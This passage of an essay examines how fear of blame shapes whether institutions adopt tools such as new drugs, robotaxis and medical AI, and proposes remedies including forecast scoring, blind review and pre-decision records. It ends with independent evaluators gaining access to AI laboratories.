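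One reply is that leaders worry about their reputations before any disaster happens. People around them can accuse them of ignoring warnings, and they may imagine how historians would judge them without considering whether any historians would survive. Reviewers can also judge decisions after smaller accidents, as they have with self-driving cars. Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about very rare catastrophes, which fits the letter from AI company employees. Many who signed it probably fear the disaster itself more than being blamed for it.

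A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 shows that, even before the worst harm has happened, companies can be blamed for deploying AI. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

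The suit could make up for some of the missing fear if it succeeds or if the prospect of more suits makes directors cautious. So far it is weak evidence that blame restrains these companies, since the filing of a claim does them little harm compared with falling behind a rival. The suit may also discourage executives from warning about risks. Madarász predicted that engineers who expect biased reviewers will avoid writing down ambiguous warnings, and a chief executive who sees plaintiffs quoting public warnings has a similar reason to stop giving them.

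## When blame falls on those who used the tool

In drug regulation and self-driving cars, fear of blame often makes people hold a tool back. Reporters can interview the victims of a drug's side effects or a robotaxi crash. The people an earlier approval would have saved are much harder to find, and most never learn that anything could have saved them.

### Good drugs that reach patients late

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay by critics of the agency, argues that FDA officials risk their careers mainly when they approve a harmful drug. If the drug kills a child, television crews visit the parents and Congress holds hearings. But when a child dies while a drug that would have cured him is still under review, his parents and doctors probably don't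 know the drug exists.

Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 people a year and its side effects would kill 20. Delaying it by a year would result in 980 more deaths. Reporters could name some of the 20, but nobody could pick out the 1,000 from all the people who died of the disease. In the worked model, this is the case with swapped shares, where the decision-maker bears much more of the blame for use than for non-use.

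The essay's best evidence is a story from Henry Miller, a doctor who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s, he led the team reviewing human insulin made by genetic engineering. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but would not sign, saying that if anything went wrong, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

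If Miller, a prominent critic of the FDA, remembers it correctly, that was a defensive decision. The FDA still approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application, so the supervisor's fear did patients little harm in this case.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, similarly argue that the FDA gives far too much weight to harm from drugs it approves compared with harm from withholding others, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this imbalance worse.

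The FDA's caution is easier to measure than its motives. Under the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo used data on the burden of each disease to calculate which standard would do patients the least expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which they treated as a terminal illness with no existing therapy, that standard would give a useless drug a 27.9% chance of passing, because dying patients lose much more by missing a good drug than by trying a useless one.

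For prostate cancer, however, the study found the usual standard too lenient. If fear of blame for bad approvals explained the standard, it should be too strict for both diseases. The use of one conventional cutoff for very different illnesses explains the pattern better, so the study is good evidence of excessive caution about some deadly diseases but weak evidence that fear of blame causes it.

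### When people notice the delay

Regulators also face blame for delay when it is visible. The critics accept in their essay that AIDS patients, who were well organised and vocal, put pressure on the FDA to release drugs sooner. In 1992, Congress set deadlines for drug reviews. Deadlines let legislators count late decisions and criticise the agency for them, even if they cannot identify a patient who died waiting.

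The deadlines may have made some reviewers hurry. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study in which Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker compared the approval times of new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004 with later safety problems. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, they found that drugs approved right on the deadline were more likely to cause problems than those approved with more time to spare. The FDA disputed the finding with its own statistics.

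A scandal can then push the agency back towards caution. Reason's *Drug Brakes* (2006) reports that the FDA slowed its approvals considerably after 2004, when it emerged that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks. The article doubts that this made patients safer, because the faster approvals that followed the 1992 law had barely changed the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, which was 3.2% in the 1980s and 3.5% in the 1990s. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar cycle in intelligence agencies, where the trigger is a false alarm rather than a harmful drug.

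In some figures, the FDA does not look overly cautious. Scientific American's *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed by Major Safety Actions* reports that, of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, 71 later left the market, received the agency's strongest warning label or prompted a safety announcement. A new warning doesn't show that approving the drug was a mistake, because most drugs with warnings still help more people than they harm. The count also covers only approved drugs, so it leaves out anyone who died waiting for a drug to be approved.

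### Robotaxis and the crashes they prevent

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its tests, Arizona suspended its permission to run them, and the company sold its self-driving business in 2020. Prosecutors charged the car's safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

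Critics blamed Uber for using self-driving technology and also for not using a capability the car already had. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own computer was driving so that the two systems would not interfere.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, could cite a stronger safety record. In September 2023, it reported that its cars had been at fault in 94% fewer accidents than human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors took the cars off the road everywhere and later closed the business.

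Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, use Cruise as their opening example. They argue that the accident counted for so much because a human driver would not have made that mistake, and that overall safety does not seem to have been a major consideration. Their account leaves out another reason for the suspension. California's regulator said Cruise had withheld footage of its car dragging the pedestrian, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. Cruise might have kept its permits if it had been open about the accident. General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding when it gave up on Cruise's robotaxis.

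Keeping self-driving cars off the road can also lead to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, compared road deaths if the cars were allowed once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with deaths if they were held back until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of scenarios, waiting never saved lives in the long run, and in some it led to more than half a million extra deaths. The early cars save a few lives each year and improve sooner because they gain experience on the road.

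The result depends on assumptions about how fast the cars improve and how quickly people adopt them. It also shows why the early policy would be hard to defend in public. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and self-driving cars that are 10% safer replace every human driver. Deaths would fall by 4,000 a year, but no one could identify the people saved, and the families of the 36,000 who still died would have a company to sue.

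By 2025, the best robotaxis were much more than 10% safer. Researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human at the wheel. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, than they would expect of human drivers in the same places. Waymo has an interest in the result, but modest errors in the comparison could not explain such a large difference.

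The political debate still focused on individual victims. In October 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat well known in its San Francisco neighbourhood, and a member of the city's governing board called for letting voters in each county decide whether to allow robotaxis. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Waymo replied that its car had braked to less than 6 miles an hour before the collision and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. The company was trying to make people consider the worse accident it said a human driver would have caused. Waymo kept its California permits after both incidents, so harm to an individual victim does not always stop deployment.

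### Who takes the blame when AI makes a mistake

Staff who work with AI may take more of the blame for its mistakes than for a colleague's. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments about a bank's lending team. In the first, 302 people imagined assessing loans with either an AI system or a human colleague, and then learned that the team had discriminated against some applicants. The story gave no sign of who was at fault. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their own responsibility at 47.8 on average if their partner was an AI and 40.8 if it was a person.

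Participants who judged someone else drew the same distinction. In the second experiment, they gave a human who had worked with AI 65.6 points for a serious failure, compared with 51.4 for one who had worked with a colleague. Across the four experiments, the difference ranged from 7 to 14 points. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people thought the AI had less freedom to act otherwise, which left more of the responsibility with the human.

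A loan officer who knew this would have a reason to prefer a human partner. The experiments don't show whether she would be safer working alone, because every participant read about a team of two. They also concern the person doing the work, and the manager who chose the AI may face more or less blame.

Companies might hope that the public will blame the software instead. In the opinion article *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) warn that blaming an algorithm can shield the executives who chose it. They discuss a 2023 lawsuit alleging that the American insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny older patients care that their doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision, which places responsibility on its own staff. The company apparently did not expect "the algorithm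 decided" to work as an excuse in court. Killoran and Park point out that judges ask which people made which decisions.

### A program that helps patients and hurts the hospital

Lehner and Yeo, who work at the American research organisation MITRE, use a numerical example to show how a hospital could lose by using an AI that helps its patients. Doctors look for cancer in 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have it. On their own, the doctors find 145 cancers and raise 180 false alarms. With the AI, they find 160 cancers and raise 160 false alarms.

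The hospital gets 2 points for each cancer found and 1 for each healthy patient correctly cleared. It loses 10 for each cancer missed and 1 for each false alarm. It scores 180 points without the AI and 400 with it. Lehner and Yeo treat this gain as the benefit to patients, although some of the points reflect the hospital's own costs, such as lawsuits over missed cancers.

They then add the credit and blame that the hospital gets when somebody works out that the AI changed a doctor's decision.

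| What the AI changed | Patients | Chance that anyone finds out | Points each time | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor found a cancer she would have missed | 25 | 1% | +5 | +1.25 |
| The doctor missed a cancer she would have found | 10 | 80% | −30 | −240 |
| A healthy patient avoided a false alarm | 90 | 1% | +5 | +4.5 |
| A healthy patient had an extra false alarm | 70 | 10% | −2 | −14 |

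Credit and blame together reduce the hospital's total with the AI from 400 points to about 152. It would have 180 without the AI, so it does better by leaving the AI off. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the ten patients whose cancers the doctors missed because of the AI. Hospitals review missed cancers, but they have little reason to ask how a doctor arrived at a correct diagnosis.

All these figures are invented, and a small change to them would reverse the result. If the penalty for each AI-related miss were 26 points instead of 30, the hospital would do slightly better with the AI.

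The comparison also assumes that nobody blames the hospital for leaving the AI off. Without it, doctors miss 25 cancers that they would have found with it. Suppose the hospital already owns the AI, and reviewers discover 20 of the 25 by running it on the stored scans. A penalty of 1.5 points for each, a twentieth of the penalty for a miss that the AI caused, would lower the hospital's total without the AI from 180 to 150 and make using it the safer choice. So in this example, blame for using the AI deters the hospital from using it only if reviewers hardly ever consider what an unused AI would have found.

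The results also depend on how doctors use the AI. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, doctors accept all of the AI's confident results and decide the other cases themselves. In another, they accept only its confident findings of cancer and never let it clear a patient. The AI then causes almost no misses, and both patients and the hospital benefit. But at the setting where the AI and the doctors differ most, patients gain about 15% less than they would if doctors also accepted its confident negative results, so protecting the hospital this way deprives patients of some of the benefit.

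An established tool can escape this kind of blame. Many American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether a prisoner will commit another crime. Some of the people it rated as safe to parole have presumably gone on to commit serious crimes, but nobody can tell what the parole board would have decided without it. If a more accurate program replaced COMPAS, reporters could calculate what COMPAS would have advised and find each crime committed by someone whom only the new program had favoured releasing. But nobody would learn of the crimes the new program had prevented by keeping other people in prison. Fear of blame could therefore lead institutions to keep an old tool when a better one is available.

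### Voters and disasters that never happen

Voters seem to punish governments little for failing to build flood defences or write emergency plans. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimate that each dollar spent on preparation prevents about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation.

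They compared spending and votes in more than 3,000 counties over five presidential elections, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparation had no detectable effect, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it went to shared needs such as clearing debris.

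One part of the analysis comes close to testing blame for non-use. If voters blamed governments for failing to prepare, the president's party should lose fewer votes after a damaging disaster in counties where the government had spent more on preparation. Healy and Malhotra found no sign of this. Federal emergency officials told them that the emphasis on relief had grown partly because critics of the response to events such as Hurricane Andrew focused on failures to help victims afterwards. Those officials had learned to fear blame for failing to deliver relief, which is also a kind of non-use, but not for failing to build a flood wall.

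Voters may care more about preparation than these results suggest. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the opposite. Hearing arguments for relief reduced support for prevention only modestly. Participants also rewarded hypothetical governors more for spending on prevention than on relief. The paper also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other ballot measures, so this support extends beyond surveys.

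Both results can be true if voters approve of prevention but rarely hear about it. The survey told participants what each governor had spent, whereas real voters would have to look it up, and news outlets don't report floods that never happen. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their voters care more about relief. Legislators who neglect flood defences for that reason are acting on mistaken expectations of blame and credit.

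### Refusing to own the tool

An institution that fears blame for ignoring an alert can avoid having alerts at all, much as the social worker in Madarász's example avoids an ambiguous phone call. Direct evidence that institutions do this is scarce, partly because a manager who refuses a tool to avoid blame can easily give its price as the reason. The clearest parallel is in patent law, where an American company that knowingly infringes a patent may have to pay up to three times the usual damages. In 2003, the Federal Trade Commission reported that some companies avoided reading their competitors' patents for that reason, and so gave up useful technical information.

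Hospitals may soon face this choice over what radiologists call opportunistic screening, in which an AI checks a scan for diseases the doctor was not looking for. Lehner and Yeo point out that wherever the hospital sets the AI's threshold, the AI will miss some illnesses that a lower threshold would have caught. A later review might conclude that the hospital should have set it lower. If a patient has a chest scan after a fall and nobody looks for early bone loss, few people would call that negligent. Once the hospital has a program that looks for it, a missed case can be traced to the threshold the hospital set. A hospital could therefore protect itself by not buying the program, even if screening would help its patients.

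Refusing a tool does not always protect an institution, though, as the tug owners without radios discovered.

### Which blame is stronger

The conditions in this table shift blame in different directions, and several often apply to the same decision. Experiments have tested some of them separately, but mostly with individual doctors or invented characters. These experiments do not show how people assign blame when the conditions conflict, such as when jurors know the names of both a patient a program harmed and a patient it would have saved.

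| Condition | Blame it strengthens | Tested? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institution has a duty to protect people | Non-use | Partly | Haidt and Baron found that responsible roles narrow the gap between acts and omissions but do not reverse it. |
| It owns the tool | Non-use | No | This is an inference from the model of blame by Malle and colleagues. |
| Its peers have adopted the tool | Non-use if most have, use if few have | Partly | Kornowicz and colleagues found that the norm in a firm changed expected regret. Participants in the study by Tobia and colleagues tended to find common practice reasonable. |
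| It has a stored warning that proved correct | Non-use | Yes, for radiologists | Mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for rejecting a correct AI flag than for using no AI. |
| People can name victims of non-use | Non-use | No | Real cases, such as the Austin shootings, suggest it, but other conditions were present too. |
| People can name victims of use | Use | No | Real cases, such as Cruise and wrongful arrests after face recognition, suggest it, but Cruise also concealed evidence. |

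## Ways to judge these decisions better

Blame for not using a tool is worth keeping because it punishes real neglect. The tug owners had no good reason to go without radios, and a police force that ignores a cheap, reliable check on its flags deserves criticism. If nobody criticised institutions for leaving useful tools unused, the institutions that dislike change would adopt such tools even more slowly.

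In the worked model, a decision-maker who bears the same fraction of every harm chooses as society would. If she bears none of the harm, she has no personal reason to choose well. Judging these decisions better therefore means blaming people more accurately, and sometimes blaming them more, for example when a program delays other patients' care and nobody traces the harm back to it.

### Judging the process or the result

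People can be held accountable for how they made a decision (*process accountability*) or for how it turned out (*outcome accountability*). Judging the process seems like the obvious remedy for outcome bias. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock's *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews many experiments that favour it, but also points out blind spots in that research.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) report that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience. It also helps if that audience cares about accuracy and sound reasoning, and if they don't know what it wants to hear. An inquiry into the hospital death would meet few of these conditions. The head of radiology made up her mind long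 before it began, and everyone would know that the family wanted to hear that the program should have been on.

When people know what their audience wants to hear, they may say it. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with real advertising agency staff, in which accountability sometimes led them to emphasize what colleagues or clients would accept over what was most accurate.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a longer test, in which 1,850 people spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The researchers gave everyone the same training, then randomly chose whether to judge each person on accuracy, on reasoning, or equally on both.

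They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

| What the forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation led a reader to revise a forecast |
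|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The forecasters judged on accuracy did best, and their lead grew over time, though the gap between individual forecasters was smaller than the gap between group averages. Those judged on reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations, which helped their readers, since 85% of revisions made a forecast more accurate. A separate group that was not held accountable scored much worse, at 0.411, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that it was not closely comparable to the others.

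This is good evidence for judging people by their results when they have many results to judge. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions and got feedback on their accuracy about three times a month, so good and bad luck had time to average out. An inquiry judges the head of radiology on one death. A hospital could reasonably judge its radiologists by their results on thousands of scans, but it should judge a rare decision by the head of radiology, such as switching off a program, mainly by how she made it.

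Process scores can also reward the wrong things. Half of each reasoning score came from measures such as how many links a forecaster posted and how many news stories they clicked on. These measures had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, and the researchers did not reveal the exact list. If an employer published such a list, employees would post many links to raise their scores. Following approved practice is also safe for the decision-maker, as Chang and colleagues point out, because anyone whose decision ends badly can claim to have done everything expected.

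### Scoring forecasts and testing rival views

Tetlock and Mellers want intelligence agencies to replace words like "might" with numerical probabilities and then compare those forecasts with what happens. If analysts give many events an 80% chance, about 80% of those events should happen. The agencies already rate analysts on how well they follow official standards of reasoning, so they could also check whether highly rated analysts make better forecasts.

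A track record would let reviewers consider more than the latest miss. It would also separate estimates from values, so a politician who finds a 1% chance of an attack intolerable could argue for acting on it but could not ask analysts to report it as 10%.

They also propose *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree settle in advance on a test and which results would change their minds. In their example, one camp thinks China wants to expand and the other thinks it is mainly defending itself. If China's navy claimed islands more aggressively than the second camp expected, that camp might have to lower its confidence in its view from 90% to 75%. Before a trial of its number-plate cameras, Austin's council could similarly have asked supporters and opponents to agree on how many extra arrests or wrongful stops would settle the matter.

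Scoring forecasts is hard where the stakes are highest, because high-stakes events tend to be rare. If attacks happen on one day in 1,000, an agency that gave every day a 0% chance would average a Brier score of 0.002, which is almost perfect, even though its forecasts would be useless. Scores for rare events therefore need to be compared with the score of a simple rival forecast, and even then they take years to become informative.

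Tetlock and Mellers also see political dangers. If an agency publishes its scores and a betting market does better, policymakers may stop listening to the agency. Some politicians may prefer to keep a convenient target for blame, and the losing side of any test can usually find an excuse. An agency director who expects these problems has good reason to let another agency publish its scores first.

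### Writing the reasons down beforehand

The head of radiology could have written down why she was switching the program off, what she expected to go wrong, and what would make her reconsider. Suppose she estimated that leaving it off would lead to one extra death every four years, and that the program's delays would do more harm than that. The chance of at least one such death in any year would be about 22%, so a death in the first year would be sad but unsurprising. If her estimate were right, two or more in one year would happen only about once in 38 years, so she could promise to run a new trial of the program if that happened.

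Such a record addresses hindsight bias by preserving an estimate made before the death, and it addresses information projection by showing what she knew at the time. The evidence that it would protect her is indirect. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist when they learned how often an AI's flags were wrong, but none of the experiments described here gave jurors an estimate that the hospital itself had made in advance. Daniel Merenstein recorded his discussion of the prostate test, but the jury still found against his training programme.

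A record can also become paperwork that protects only its author. A manager who lists every possible danger can later point to the one that occurred. Others will write as little as possible, as Madarász predicts for ambiguous warnings. Requiring a few numbers and a definite condition for reconsidering the decision would make both harder to do, especially if someone checked a random sample of records when nothing had gone wrong.

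### Protection for people who follow guidelines

A legislature can shield professionals who follow an approved guideline, so that they expect less blame for leaving out a test or tool the guideline doesn't recommend. Maine tried this in the 1990s in four medical specialties, including radiology. Doctors could cite the guidelines in their defence, but patients could not use them to prove negligence. Doctors hardly ever used the defence, and state officials found no measurable effect on claims or insurance premiums.

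Kentucky's bail law had a much clearer effect, although it only made a recommendation. This may be because it gave judges a definite answer for each defendant, whereas lawyers can argue about whether a medical guideline fits a particular patient.

This kind of protection depends on how good the guideline is. An outdated guideline can keep a useless test in use for years, and a supplier that influences a new one can make its product the choice that is safe from blame. Guidelines should therefore allow for local evidence, such as a hospital's own trial, as Berz's proposal does.

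### Hiding the outcome and counting the quiet cases

Warning reviewers about hindsight does little, so it is better to keep the outcome from them. Caplan and colleagues found that knowing the outcome sways even professional reviewers. If a patient died after a radiologist missed a bleed on a scan, the hospital could mix that scan into a batch of ordinary ones and ask ten other radiologists to read the batch. If seven of them also missed the bleed, it would be hard to call the original radiologist careless.

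Reviewing the decision to switch off the program takes more preparation. Reviewers could read the trial results and staffing figures as they stood that day, alongside files from hospitals where nobody died, and say what they would have done. But whoever assembles the files knows about the death and may pick the most damning pages. Reviewers may also guess what happened, and newspaper readers will already know. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which people who knew the outcome showed less hindsight bias and outcome bias after explaining how the opposite could have happened.

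Blind review still starts from a case that went wrong. An institution can correct for this by also reviewing decisions chosen at random. In the hypothetical police example, a sample of 200 from the 10,009 flags would most likely contain no future attackers. Reviewers would see how much work it would have taken to follow up those flags, and how little that work would usually have achieved.

But a random sample can reassure people too much, because the same 200 files would look harmless even if the force had missed an easy way to find the nine attackers. Reviewers need to see the failures as well as the sample. Somebody other than the police should choose what to count, since counting only wasted officer hours will make non-use look good and counting only arrests will make it look bad.

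### Expiry dates

A law can let a capability lapse on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Supporters then have to argue for keeping it, whereas under a permanent law opponents have to argue for ending it. An expiry date helps when people fear being blamed for giving up a power just before an attack.

Expiry dates have a mixed record in American surveillance law. The power to collect phone records lapsed only after the NSA had stopped using it, and collection under Section 702 continued after that law expired. The Section 702 deadline forced a vote, but no one had to find out how much the FBI's searches had achieved.

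An expiry date might even make renewal more attractive. In experiments by Feldman and Wong, people were more willing to continue a failing project when continuing it required them to act. Similarly, a legislator who votes to renew a surveillance law can claim to have done something about terrorism. Requiring an independent evaluation several months before the vote would help, provided the power ends if the evaluation isn't done by then. Bans could expire on the same terms, so that a city that drops its cameras would have to reassess what it gave up.

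### A record for an AI release

Suppose the company with the model that finds software flaws is deciding who should have it. Its record might contain the entries below. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | What the company writes before acting |
|---|---|
| Decision | Give 50 software suppliers access for 90 days, with no public release |
| Chance that criminals use a software flaw to shut down a hospital in that time | 4% with this decision, 6% if no outsider has access, 9% after a public release |
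| Main costs | A 0.1% chance that someone steals the model from a supplier, and slower fixes for firms without access |
| Expected errors | One reported flaw in five will be wrong, and each will waste about four hours |
| Disagreement | Two of the nine staff consulted wanted a public release, for the reasons attached |
| Grounds for reconsidering early | A rival releases an equally capable model, or suppliers fix fewer than half of the flaws within 30 days |
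| Expiry | The decision ends after 90 days, when the company compares these estimates with the results and chooses again |

If criminals shut down a hospital in the sixth week, people will say that the company should have released the model. The record would show that the company had put the chance of such an attack at 4% and thought a release would raise it. Reviewers couldn't tell from one attack whether 4% was right, but they could check the smaller forecasts. If the company had predicted that a fifth of the reported flaws would turn out to be wrong and half did, reviewers would have reason to doubt its larger forecasts too. They could also fault the company if a rival had released a similar model in the second week and the company hadn't reconsidered its decision.

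The entry on disagreement would have helped in the OpenAI case, where the public still doesn't know how often managers overruled staff who wanted to call the police.

The obvious weakness is the 9% estimate. Executives who want to withhold the model for commercial reasons could choose that number to justify doing so, and those who want to release it could write 3%. The estimate can't be checked against a track record because this kind of catastrophe has never happened, so someone outside the company needs to see how it arrived at its figures.

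### What evaluators inside a laboratory can check

Outside evaluators began to get that kind of access in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety and wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it did.

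*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes. Under the older, weaker terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the company's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have blocked that review, though it removed nothing.

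Evaluators can compare what a company says in public with what it believes in private. Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Evaluators can also show how thin the evidence is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that one finding about a model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

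With a release record like the one above, they could check whether the company wrote it before the outcome, whether the 9% came from tests or from a meeting, and whether anyone acted on the grounds for reconsidering. They could not tell from inside the company how many hospitals had installed the fixes.

The public may have to take the evaluators' word for what they found. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but information a laboratory considers a trade secret can also be evidence of risk, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) explains.

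Evaluators' access is also limited. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models for that assessment. Reuters also reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators. A company could favour lenient ones and then use their approval to deflect blame.

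The evaluators have reputations to protect too. Like drug regulators, they may expect more blame for a harmful approval than for a needless delay. They could publish numerical forecasts with their verdicts so that readers could check a few years later whether they had been too cautious.
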